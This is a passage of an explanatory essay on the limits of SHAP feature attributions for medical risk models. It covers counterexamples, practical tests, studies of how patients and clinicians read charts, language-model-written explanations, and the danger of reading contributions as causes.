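The theorem concerns the worst case. It applies only to models flexible enough to bend in different places, such as neural networks, and to features that can take many values, so it doesn't cover a yes-or-no feature such as family history. The bars do show how a purely linear model responds. To test SHAP in practice, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used SHAP to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did little better than chance in almost every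 case. LIME and other methods that examine only the area around one example sometimes did much better on the tables, but they often failed too. None of the datasets described patients and none of the models were boosted trees, so the experiments can't show how often SHAP would mislead users of a typical health model.

### Counterexamples and a proposed repair

A more basic objection is that SHAP can give no credit to the one fact that settles a prediction. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, demonstrate this with a model that has only two yes-or-no features. With their numbers rescaled as risks of a heart attack, and their features renamed, it looks like this:

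| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **No diabetes** | 5% | 25% |
| **Diabetes** | 20% | 20% |

A model predicts a 20% risk for a man with diabetes and high blood pressure. The model does not use blood pressure for people with diabetes, so his diabetes alone determines the prediction. If all four combinations of having or not having each condition are equally common, the average prediction is 17.5%. SHAP attributes the entire 2.5-point difference to his blood pressure and none of it to his diabetes.

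Diabetes gets zero because its effects cancel out. Learning about it first raises the average prediction from 17.5% to 20%, while learning about it after high blood pressure lowers the prediction from 22.5% to 20%. Changing the baseline doesn't solve the problem. If the baseline is a person who has neither condition, diabetes gets 5 percentage points and high blood pressure gets 10.

In this research, a feature is *relevant* if it belongs to a smallest possible set of facts that guarantees the prediction, whatever the person's other features are. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can get a Shapley value of zero, an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero value, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur in yes-or-no models with any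 number of features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives similar examples for models whose predictions change smoothly, so sudden jumps between categories are not the cause.

These proofs show that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common. The heart attack model is odd because it predicts a higher risk for people with high blood pressure alone than for people with both conditions, and *A Refutation* leaves how often such functions arise to later research. SHAP's defenders could also reply that it explains why the man's risk differs from the average, and that the average does depend on blood pressure. But a patient who sees a bar for blood pressure and none for diabetes will probably expect his predicted risk to fall if his blood pressure does, when it would stay at 20%.

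*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends these methods more generally. It calls the demand for perfectly defined methods "explainability perfectionism" and accepts the criticisms mainly as a guide for research. That position is reasonable for an analyst who can follow up a suspicious chart with other checks, but less reassuring for a patient who sees only one chart.

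The critics want to keep Shapley's rule but change what it divides. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) replaces the average prediction for each set of known features with a score of 1 if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. A program called nuSHAP implements this method. In the heart attack example, diabetes then gets 1 and blood pressure gets 0. But the numbers are no longer percentage points and don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. For a model that outputs a risk, someone also has to decide how small a change counts as "the same prediction".

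The scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, meaning no known method is fast in every case. For complex models, nuSHAP therefore checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so a feature set that passes might still fail for someone outside the sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. Their claim of "essentially no correlation" is too strong, because the average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and about 0.7 on another. However, it was below 0.5 for all three boosted-tree models and zero for images of handwritten digits. Low overlap doesn't prove that SHAP is wrong, because the two programs measure different things.

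### When two methods give different reasons

SHAP and LIME may produce different explanations for the same prediction. Researchers call this the *disagreement problem*, a phrase from the title of a 2022 paper by Krishna and colleagues. It can arise even if both programs work correctly, because each measures a feature's contribution differently.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units what they thought of conflicting explanations. They saw a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each of two patients, it listed the top three factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, only one method's list included the vital sign that later set off the alarm. For the other, both lists included it but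 ranked it differently.

The conflicts did not trouble the clinicians much if the prediction was right. They would examine the patient anyway, and some remarked that different evidence often leads to the same decision. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Twelve linked their trust to whether an explanation fitted their own thinking, and one preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth".

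This is only mild reassurance, because every prediction in the interviews was correct, so nobody had to decide which explanation to believe when the alert itself might be false. Intensive care staff can also examine the patient within minutes, which most lay users cannot do. Choosing the explanation that fits one's own view tests how convincing it is rather than whether it matches the model. Even the match with the vital sign that set off the alarm is an imperfect test, because a model that gives hours of warning may have relied on a different sign that changed earlier.

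### Five tests before anyone sees the chart

An analyst should answer these questions before release, because end users can't. The tests below need access to the model and a few dozen real records, including some from patients close to the threshold for action.

1. **Explain an artificial model whose weights are known.** The analyst replaces the real model with a simple sum and runs the same SHAP program with the same settings. Kumar and colleagues show that when the features are independent, each contribution should equal the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. With Ruth's model and the clinic's average patient, the answers should be −1, −2 and +1.5. The analyst should also include a feature with a weight of zero, such as a record number. The test fails if the contributions are wrong by more than sampling error or if the record number gets a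 bar. If only features that are correlated with others get the wrong values, the program is probably using conditional averages. Passing shows that the software and settings work for a simple sum, but the real model may contain joint effects that no set of bars can display well.

2. **Repeat the calculation with other random seeds and baselines.** A seed fixes which random samples the program draws. If a new seed changes the largest factor, or turns a bar from raising the risk to lowering it, the program needs more samples. The same applies when the analyst draws a new comparison group of, say, 100 people from the same population. Moving to a deliberately different baseline is another matter, because the bars ought to change. The failure there is a chart that doesn't name its baseline, or advice that holds for only one of them, such as telling Ruth that her weight is nothing to worry about.

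3. **Retrain the model on resampled data.** The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the original records, allowing repeats, trains the model again and explains the same patients. After 20 rounds or so, a failure looks like this: Daniel's risk stays near 34%, but his main reason is his BMI in half the rounds and his waist measurement in the other half. Each chart may be faithful to its own model, but "your BMI is the main reason" is then an accident of the training data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that better software can't remove this problem. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every pair of features in order. The sensible response is to give up the ordering and show BMI and waist measurement as one factor, "body size". If Daniel's risk itself jumps around, the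 model is unstable and the explanation is a secondary concern.

4. **Compare methods, with a pass mark chosen in advance.** Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, did something similar across models. Before comparing the top five SHAP features from their three best models, they set a minimum overlap of 0.60, calculated as the number of shared features divided by the number of different features on the lists. For two lists of five, that means at least four in common, because three in common gives only 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. An analyst can apply the same rule to SHAP and LIME. Low overlap is a failure, and so is a factor that raises the risk according to one method and lowers it according to the other. The comparison can't identify which method is at fault, and agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness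 if both methods fill in unknown features in the same way.

5. **Change the input and see whether the prediction moves.** This is the most direct test, because it consults the model itself. The analyst changes one feature to other realistic values, keeps the rest fixed and records each new prediction. The explanation fails if a feature with a long bar makes no difference, as with blood pressure in the man with diabetes, or if a feature with no bar makes a large one. It also fails if users will read a positive bar as "less of this would lower the risk" and the model does the opposite. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough of these trials will detect whether a model responds to a feature, provided that its output can't change too abruptly. In their example, checking ten features together takes about 20,000 predictions to catch over 90% of the models that respond. By the same formula, a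 single feature needs only five. The analyst should also change some features in pairs. If either of two symptoms is enough to trigger a referral, removing one at a time will make both look irrelevant.

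## Presenting the explanation to non-experts

A chart that passes all five tests can still mislead people who think the bars mean more than they do. An analyst can compare SHAP values with the model's behaviour, but only an experiment with readers can show how they interpret a bar of 11.7 points for Daniel's age. Experiments so far suggest that most people can identify the longest bar but few can explain what its length measures.

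### What readers understood in the QCancer study

Rago and colleagues tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, using Joyce and other fictional patients who might have gastro-oesophageal cancer. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half of each group also saw charts of Occlusion-1, the simpler method that resets one feature at a time to its baseline value. The other half saw the Occlusion-1 results as sentences, such as one saying that Joyce's age "increased this risk by 28.743% (relative to age of 40)".

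Each person read about four patients, one at low risk and one at high risk for each type of explanation. For each patient, they named the most important feature and rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood the explanation and how much they would trust it. On a new page, they then had to choose the correct meaning of a feature's percentage from four options.

Most participants identified the top feature correctly for at least three of the four patients (72% of the public and 86% of the medical students). Understanding what the percentage meant was much harder. Converted from odds, the results give a member of the public about a 32% probability of choosing the right meaning for SHAP, and a medical student about 24%. Neither group was reliably better than the 25% expected from guessing. For Occlusion-1, the probability was about 24% for the public and 39% for the students, and the students'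 result was better than guessing. When Rago and colleagues compared the two methods directly, they found no clear difference in either group.

The wording of the question partly explains the poor results. The correct answer described a SHAP percentage as "a representative importance" of the feature's value, relative to the baseline and based on different values of the other features. One wrong answer, "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", is nearly right for Joyce. The baseline, a healthy 40-year-old woman, has a risk close to zero, so Joyce's bars divide up almost the whole 32%. Rago and colleagues accept that the task may have been too difficult. But a note above each SHAP chart had described the percentages in much the same words as the correct answer, so people only had to recognise them.

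Another wrong answer, that the percentage is the change in risk if the feature returned to its baseline value, would do more harm in a clinic. This is true of Occlusion-1 but not of SHAP, so a smoker who reads her SHAP chart this way will misjudge how much the model's estimate depends on her smoking.

The ratings favoured Occlusion-1, especially as text. The table shows how many points higher people rated each Occlusion-1 format than the SHAP chart, with statistically significant differences in bold:

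| | Public: understanding | Public: trust | Students: understanding | Students: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 text | **0.80** | **0.46** | **0.67** | 0.23 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.51 | **0.57** |

The Occlusion-1 text differed from the SHAP chart in both method and format, so either could explain its advantage. Format is the more likely reason for the public, who found the Occlusion-1 chart no easier than the SHAP chart but rated the text about one point easier than the Occlusion-1 chart, which showed the same numbers. The students showed no such preference for text, perhaps because they read more charts.

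Rago and colleagues did not test a text version of SHAP because they thought an accurate description would be too complicated for most users and a simplified one would misrepresent the method. This is a serious problem for health workers who explain SHAP charts to patients aloud, since they have to put the charts into words.

The study also had no group that saw the risk without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the three formats was better than no explanation. Participants rated their trust in the explanation, which is different from trust in the prediction of 32%.

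### Satisfaction with different formats

Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, included a group that saw no explanation. They asked 1,252 adults in Canada 20 questions about sleep, work, friends and other parts of their lives, and a model used the answers to predict each person's well-being on a scale from 0 to 100. The model was a regression, so the researchers could explain it from its weights without needing SHAP. They randomly assigned people to see the five most influential factors as numbers, text, a chart or an interactive tool that let them change their answers. A fifth group saw only how their score compared with other people's, and a sixth saw only the score.

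People who saw any of the four explanations of the model rated their satisfaction 0.78 to 0.91 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw only the score. This is unsurprising, because the questionnaire asked how satisfying the explanation was, and people who saw only the score had not received one. Satisfaction did not differ clearly among the four formats, so the public's preference for text in the QCancer study may not hold for simpler explanations. The model's scores differed from the results of a standard well-being questionnaire by an average of 12.6 points, but satisfaction with the explanation had no clear relation to the size of this error.

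If a service chooses an explanation format by asking users which one they like, it will learn little about whether that format helps them notice a bad prediction.

### Missing units, dates and definitions

Even data scientists can misread SHAP. In a 2020 study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about SHAP and a tool for additive models. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Since people who build models for a living had this trouble, a clear layout alone is unlikely to be enough for a community health worker.

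A short introduction can help non-experts understand a SHAP chart. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood measurements, such as sodium and haemoglobin, to warn when a patient's heart failure is likely to get worse. Each person saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP chart, a table of "what if" scenarios and a simple rule based on two measurements. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, and many praised its bars and colours for giving a quick overview. Yet seven were unsure at some point what the values meant, and one cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". Most found the chart intuitive once the interviewer had explained the labels and units. They also asked for the normal range of each blood measurement,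 which a standard SHAP chart doesn't include.

Haas and colleagues did not test whether the staff could interpret a new chart correctly, so "intuitive" is only the staff's opinion. Unlike someone who opens a health app at home, the staff also knew all seven blood measurements from their daily work and could ask an interviewer questions.

Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, watched 15 people without medical expertise use a diabetes tool. It had a waterfall chart of risk factors, made with a different explanation program, and controls for changing age, weight and smoking. The researchers had recruited the participants through friends, classmates and family, and most had a background in science or technology. Even so, one didn't know that "T2D" stood for type 2 diabetes. Some weren't sure whether the percentage was the chance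 of having diabetes now or of getting it later, or whether it covered ten years or a lifetime. One participant said the waterfall chart made sense, "but not at first glance", and another thought it wouldn't help the average person. They found an ordinary bar chart of their own risk beside the population average much clearer.

Confusion over the period a risk covers matters because a 34% risk over ten years and a 34% risk over a lifetime call for different decisions. A chart of factors will not help a reader who has mistaken one for the other.

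Ngai and colleagues also compared how well nine of the participants thought they understood the tool with how well they explained it in interviews. Six understood the risk estimate and chart better than they thought, and three understood them less well, including one who was badly overconfident. The sample is tiny, and the researchers scored the interviews themselves, but the results are a reason not to rely on people's own ratings of their understanding. In the QCancer study, members of the public rated their understanding of SHAP charts at 5.6 out of 10 on average, but did little better than guessing when asked to choose the correct meaning.

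### Turning SHAP values into prose with a language model

Since many people find text easier than charts, developers have begun to use language models to write it. The process usually has three steps:

1. The prediction model estimates the person's risk, and SHAP software calculates each feature's contribution.
2. A program puts these numbers into a prompt, along with the names and values of the features, what the model is for and how accurate it is. The prompt also specifies the audience and the length.
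3. The language model writes a short explanation, which the user sees beside the chart or instead of it.

The language model is therefore a third possible source of error, after the prediction model and the SHAP calculation. Its text may be wrong even if both sets of numbers are right. For example, it could turn "obesity: +9.7 points" into "losing weight would lower your risk by about 10 points", but SHAP values don't measure the effect of losing weight.

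*ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports that lay people found SHAP charts easier to understand with a written explanation, and easier still when a language model had adapted the explanation to the context. The adaptation made little difference to experts.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, ran a larger test with 128 people, who each saw seven explanation charts with and without text. Two of the charts used SHAP. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, wrote the text from an image of each chart and some background. On a five-point scale, the text raised people's ratings of how well they understood the model from 3.61 to 3.96, and of their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People gave their lowest ratings of understanding to the SHAP summary chart, which has a dot for every case.

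The researchers did not test what people had understood. Their statistical analysis linked nearly all of the rise in trust to the rise in self-rated understanding, but the same pattern would appear if people only felt better informed. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the chart, or they may not have read much of it.

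The prompt also included an instruction to mention improvements in accuracy where possible. For a chart that highlighted faults on circuit boards, the language model wrote that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Someone who trusted the prediction more after reading this may have been responding to the evidence of improved accuracy rather than to the explanation. That would be reasonable, but a service could give people the same evidence in one sentence without SHAP or a language model.

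### Fluent text and the placebo result

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text of this kind helps readers make better judgements. The results are limited evidence about patients because the readers were language models and the task was to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use.

A boosted-tree model predicted the weekly electricity use of a house near Paris from the date, public holidays and the previous seven weeks' use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the SHAP values for 60 weeks into explanations of up to 200 words. An earlier study had found that the same process produced clear and plausible text. The same two language models then acted as judges in five experiments, making 2,730 judgements in all. They always saw the forecast and the data behind it, and the comparisons below differ only in whether they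 also saw the text:

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in the experiment with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how a change in the data would alter the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error for a new week, after five examples with or without text | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast is unreliable because its data are corrupted | 30.0% | 15.0% |

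Only the fall in the last row was statistically significant. The other results don't rule out a small benefit, but they aren't good evidence of one.

The placebo was an explanation written for a different week, so it was as fluent as the real text but described the wrong forecast. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the placebo. Their accuracy with the placebo was 45.8%, almost the same as without text.

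Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. The evidence is only suggestive. The increase with placebo text narrowly missed statistical significance, and the study was too small to show that real and placebo text have the same effect. In the first experiment, adding text to the SHAP values and accuracy figures did not clearly raise confidence. Adding the SHAP values and accuracy figures raised it more, from 3.33 to 3.81, but did not clearly improve accuracy either.

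The experiment with corrupted data is more worrying. The researchers changed the records of past electricity use so that winter weeks looked unusually low and summer weeks unusually high. The SHAP values correctly described how the model used these false figures, and the language models turned the SHAP values into sensible-sounding prose that didn't mention the odd figures. The judges accepted 85% of the bad forecasts as reliable with the text, compared with 70% without it.

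A similar error in a clinic might be typing a body mass index of 13 instead of 31. A fluent paragraph about how the patient's low weight reduces his risk of diabetes would be faithful to the model, but it could distract a busy health worker from a number she should have questioned. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing users a separate warning about unusual data before the explanation.

People may be more or less easily reassured than these judges. Both language models were more than a year old when the study came out, and a newer one might detect the strange data. The results are still a good reason to test such text on wrong predictions as well as typical ones before patients see it.

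### Asking questions instead of reading a chart

A conversational assistant lets users ask for the explanation they want, which could help people who don't know which chart to look at. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared an assistant with a dashboard of several charts and controls. Both gave access to the same heart disease model, SHAP values and "what if" calculations.

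In one assistant for explaining predictions, the language model only works out what the user is asking for and chooses the calculation to run. The program then inserts the results into sentences and tables written in advance. The language model never sees the results, so it can't misreport them, and patients' records don't go to the company that runs the model.

The comparison had only five usable participants, all with a background in healthcare. The researchers excluded five others because their answers showed signs of AI use or other dishonesty. Results with the assistant and the dashboard differed most clearly when participants had to name the factor that contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the assistant, four of the five named that patient's top factor. With the dashboard, all five named the factor that mattered most across all patients, because the charts for one patient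 and for all patients were side by side and it wasn't obvious which one answered the question.

Participants generally found the assistant easier to use and its explanations clearer, but their typical trust rating was the same for both tools. All three interviewed participants wanted a tool that combined the two. With so few people, the results can give designers ideas but can't support conclusions about users in general.

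The assistant also created a new misunderstanding. When asked to describe the prediction model, one participant named the language model that ran the chat. Either model can fail while the other works well. A patient might trust a poor heart disease model because she has found a chatbot reliable for recipes and letters, or doubt a good one because of a clumsy reply.

An assistant can also answer the wrong question. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 sample requests, and the best chose the right calculation, with the right details, about 90% of the time. When a request didn't specify a patient, some models used patient 0 or patient 1 without mentioning it. The user would then get a correct explanation of a different patient's risk. Every answer should therefore include the name of the patient and the prediction it explains.

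### Daniel's result in three forms

A service can avoid many of these problems by writing a few fixed sentences and letting software fill in the numbers. Daniel, the imaginary man of 61 with a 34% risk of type 2 diabetes, can serve as an example. Suppose that the model predicts risk over the next ten years. A caption for his SHAP chart might be:

> Daniel's estimated risk of developing type 2 diabetes in the next ten years is 34 in 100. The average estimate for local people is 10 in 100. The bars divide this difference among his age (11.7 points), obesity (9.7) and family history (2.7). They do not show how much his risk would fall if one of these changed.

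The caption gives the full name of the disease and the period, which Ngai and colleagues' participants lacked. It also identifies the baseline, and a careful reader can check that the numbers roughly add up. Rounding to whole points would spoil this check, because 12, 10 and 3 make 25 rather than 24. But the caption is long, and it doesn't show the joint effect of age and obesity. Its last sentence is included only because so many people would otherwise draw the wrong conclusion.

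A health worker could say something much shorter:

> The model estimates your risk at 34 in 100, well above the local average of 10 in 100, mainly because of your age and weight. Your family history adds a little.

This wording is easy to remember and translate. It keeps the order of the factors, which is the part of a SHAP chart that people read best, but leaves out the size of each contribution. The word "because" is risky, since it accurately describes the model's calculation but Daniel may think it refers to causes in his body. Starting with "the model" reduces that risk a little.

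A "what if" statement answers a different question:

> For someone of your age and family history who is not obese, the model's estimate is 14 in 100.

The analyst gets the 14% figure by running the model again with obesity changed from yes to no. In this example, if 30% of local people are obese, the analyst can also calculate it from figures already given. The model's average prediction for Daniel's age and family history, with obesity unknown, is 20%, and 0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 14 = 20.

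The difference between 34 and 14 is 20 points, about twice the length of Daniel's obesity bar. Both the difference and the bar are correct. The bar is shorter because the baseline population already includes some obese people, and because SHAP splits joint effects between the features involved.

The "what if" statement is the easiest of the three to check against the model, and it concerns something Daniel might be able to change. However, it doesn't account for his whole risk, and he can't add up several such statements. It also compares him with other people instead of predicting what would happen to him. The similar-sounding statement "If you lost weight, your risk would fall to 14 in 100" is a claim about the effect of losing weight.

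Users and designers can easily miss that difference. Six of the 15 staff Haas and colleagues interviewed at first mistook three separate "what if" scenarios for one patient's results over time. One cardiologist said that a sodium level of 155 in the table would be incompatible with life, and warned that another scenario might prompt someone to give a transfusion just to raise a patient's haemoglobin. In Ngai and colleagues' tool, changing a person's weight did not change their cholesterol, which could create a combination unlike anything in the model's training data. When one participant lowered the weight, the predicted risk rose.

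The short version is the best place to start for most users, and the caption should be available to anyone who wants the details. The "what if" statement should appear only for changes that are possible, safe and supported by medical evidence.

Before release, the service should test the wording on people like those who will use it, by asking them questions that have correct answers. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which participants study explanations for two sample cases and then answer five questions about each of two new ones. For Daniel's chart, the service could ask what the model would predict for an otherwise identical man who was not obese. Anyone who answers 24 in 100 has mistakenly subtracted the obesity bar from the total, which means the caption needs more work.

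## Recognising explanations that are plausible but misleading

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader. Four mistakes make plausible explanations dangerous: treating a feature's contribution to a prediction as a cause of the outcome, treating agreement with medical knowledge as proof of quality, drawing conclusions that a chart doesn't support, and believing a chart that someone designed to deceive. The first three can happen even when SHAP has none of the technical faults an analyst would test for.

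### Reading a contribution as a cause

Helen, an imaginary woman with severe high blood pressure, sees a chart in a health app showing that her blood pressure medicine raises her predicted risk of a stroke, so she stops taking it. The chart correctly shows how the medicine affected the model's prediction, but stopping it has made her more likely to have a stroke.

Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 people have high blood pressure, half of them severely, and doctors mostly prescribe the medicine to the severe cases. It prevents a quarter of strokes in both groups:

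| | Strokes among people who take the medicine | Strokes among people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | 60 of 400 (15%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| **Mild** | 3 of 100 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| **Everyone** | 63 of 500 (12.6%) | 36 of 500 (7.2%) |

The medicine helps in both groups, but the people who take it have more strokes overall because most of them were at high risk to begin with. Severity is a *confounder*, which means it affects both who takes the medicine and who has a stroke.

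If the app's model uses only whether someone takes the medicine, it predicts a risk of 12.6% for Helen. The average prediction is 9.9%, so the medicine's SHAP bar shows +2.7 points. The bar accurately describes the model, whose estimate would fall to 7.2% if Helen told the app she had stopped taking the medicine. But actually stopping would raise her real risk from 15% to 20%.

Adding severity to the model might not correct the chart. Interventional SHAP would now give the medicine a bar of −1.7 points, but conditional SHAP would still give it about +0.9, because taking the medicine suggests that a person's condition is severe.

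*Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* (Grout, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts who will develop high blood pressure. Blood pressure medicines had high SHAP values in this model. This may have been because some patients taking them already had the condition but their doctors had not yet recorded it. The researchers also excluded people who took such medicines but had no diagnosis, which may have strengthened the pattern because the remaining people on the medicines were those who did get a diagnosis.

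A chart of factors describes causes of the model's output, so readers can easily mistake them for causes of the predicted outcome. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives the example of an algorithm that rates people's risk of long-term unemployment. Being 56 or over may cause the algorithm to give someone a high rating, but a reader might conclude that being that age causes unemployment.

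Readers who rely on common sense will notice only the false causes that look odd. In an article in SHAP's own documentation, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated the customers of a subscription service, so they knew what caused people to renew. Their model gave higher predictions to customers who reported more software bugs, because these customers needed the product more and the data did not include their need. Higher spending on advertising also raised the prediction, which seems plausible, but advertising had no effect on renewals in the simulation. The data included the confounders in this case, but the model used advertising as a convenient summary of them.

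If an explanation linked both bugs and advertising to customer retention, no manager would add bugs, but many would spend more on advertising. A health app's explanation that exercise lowers someone's risk is similarly believable, even if the pattern exists partly because illness stops people from exercising. In the advertising example, a method that adjusts for confounders correctly found no evidence that advertising worked, but such methods can adjust only for confounders included in the data. Sarpong and Commey point out that interpreting attributions as causes requires a separate causal model.

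Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether explanations change what lay people believe about causes, in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. In two experiments, 364 people advised a friend, Tom, on how to increase his salary. Some learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000. Others also saw a "what if" explanation for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

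People who saw the explanations recommended the corresponding actions more strongly than those who saw only the prediction. They did not think the factors were better predictors of salary, which suggests that the explanations changed their beliefs about causes. The effect was fairly small in the first experiment, and neither experiment used SHAP or a health example. But *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, reports the same tendency in a health task, where one participant said, "I can not change my age, but I'm able to reduce my weights."

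A warning can help. In Tešić and Hahn's second experiment, some people read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations did not show what causes a higher salary. Their recommendations were about as strong as those of people who had seen no explanation. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, a paper on predicting calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, has a similar warning in the caption of its SHAP chart.

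The clearest sign that an explanation may mislead is a factor that people have because they are already ill, or because someone suspects they are, such as a medicine, test, hospital visit or symptom. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of people taking GLP-1 drugs, warns that its most influential factors may be markers of severe disease or complex treatment. In charts for patients, a service could combine a medicine and the condition it treats into one bar, such as "high blood pressure and its treatment", and tell patients not to stop a medicine because of the chart.

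### Treating agreement with medical knowledge as proof

A chart can also be convincing because its factors match what doctors already know. Le and Ton built neural networks that score people's risk of 13 chronic diseases. They thought lay users might distrust SHAP explanations that no medical professional had checked, so they compared the top three SHAP factors for each disease with published research. They found support for every factor and concluded that their approach "can be broadly trusted for chronic disease prediction".

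Smoking was the top factor for chronic bronchitis and weight was the top factor for diabetes, so those models had probably learned real patterns. If an interview number had been the top factor instead, the researchers would have known that something was wrong.

But the comparison was too easy to pass, because Le and Ton looked for supporting research after they had seen the factors. Several of their matches have other explanations or depend on a generous reading:

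| Factor and disease | Support that Le and Ton cite | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check-ups and high cholesterol | Check-ups help people manage their risk factors | People often learn that they have high cholesterol at a check-up |
| Difficulty walking and stroke | Physical activity lowers the risk of stroke | A stroke can make walking difficult |
| Education and cancer | Skin cancer is linked to higher socioeconomic development, and colorectal cancer to lower socioeconomic status | A link in either direction counts as support |

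They also counted employment and marital status as signs of age, which is reasonable but gives a surprising factor a second way to match. One of the supporting statements contradicts the argument by giving coronary heart disease a higher incidence at ages 35 to 64 than at 65 to 94, presumably by mistake.

A comparison with the literature is weak evidence if no likely result would have counted as a failure. In a stricter test, doctors would write down which factors they expected to matter, and in which direction, before seeing the results. They would also judge whether some low-ranked factors matched the literature, without knowing their rank. If these matched as often as the high-ranked factors, the agreement would be little evidence about the model.

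Even a strict comparison with the literature can't show how well a model predicts. Both models passed this comparison, but Le and Ton's model for chronic bronchitis and related lung diseases identified 76% of the people who had them, while the asthma model identified only 54% of people with asthma.

Daniel's diabetes prediction shows the problem more clearly. Suppose the model behind it is well calibrated and never gives anyone a risk above 50%. A second model doubles every prediction. The percentages in brackets are each factor's share of the gap between the baseline and Daniel's risk:

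| | Baseline | Age | Obesity | Family history | Daniel's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 11.7 points (49%) | 9.7 points (40%) | 2.7 points (11%) | 34% |
| Doubled model | 20% | 23.3 points (49%) | 19.3 points (40%) | 5.3 points (11%) | 68% |

Suppose a model predicts risk accurately, and a second model doubles each of its predictions. SHAP gives both models the same factors with the same shares, so a doctor who approves these for the first model has to approve them for the second, although its predictions are twice the true risk. The second model's SHAP bars are twice as long, but few readers know how long they should be. Its AUROC is unchanged, because AUROC measures only ranking and doubling every prediction keeps people in the same order.

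The best clue that a SHAP explanation is misleading is its baseline, which is the model's average prediction. If about 10 in every 100 local people develop diabetes over the period, an average prediction of 20% must be wrong. A chart that shows only shares or a ranking leaves the baseline out. Even a sensible baseline doesn't show that the explanation is sound, because a model can be right on average and still exaggerate the differences between people. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* therefore puts SHAP after the choice of a well-calibrated model with evidence of clinical usefulness.

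Checking factors against medical knowledge is more useful while developers are still building the model. Grout and colleagues showed the top SHAP features for each disease to a clinician, who suggested changes to the training process where necessary. The researchers retrained the model and repeated the analysis until the clinician was satisfied. This can catch patterns like the one with asthma and pneumonia. But once developers have adjusted a model until its factors look right, they can't present those factors as independent evidence that the model is good.

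A model that uses sensible factors can still perform worse in a new place. Grout and colleagues trained a diabetes model on US patients from outside Maryland. Its AUROC was 0.92, but this fell to 0.83 for patients in Maryland. They could find this drop only by testing the model there.

Le and Ton acknowledge that agreement with the literature doesn't guarantee trustworthiness. Their example is heart disease, which was less common among the women in their data. They cite research suggesting that doctors overlook the disease in women and treat it less aggressively because they believe women are at lower risk. If doctors miss cases in women, the data will understate women's risk, and so will a model trained on that data. The model's explanation may look right because it repeats a mistake that doctors already make.

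### Filling in what the chart leaves out

Readers can also draw false conclusions from a chart they have understood correctly. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK four types of explanation for predictions about chronic diseases. Most participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models were simple enough that the researchers knew every explanation was accurate, so any misunderstanding came from the reader or the presentation.

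For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to only one of them. For example, a bar chart showed how important each feature was to the model overall, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants could use the chart to judge whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher BMI would increase the predicted risk.

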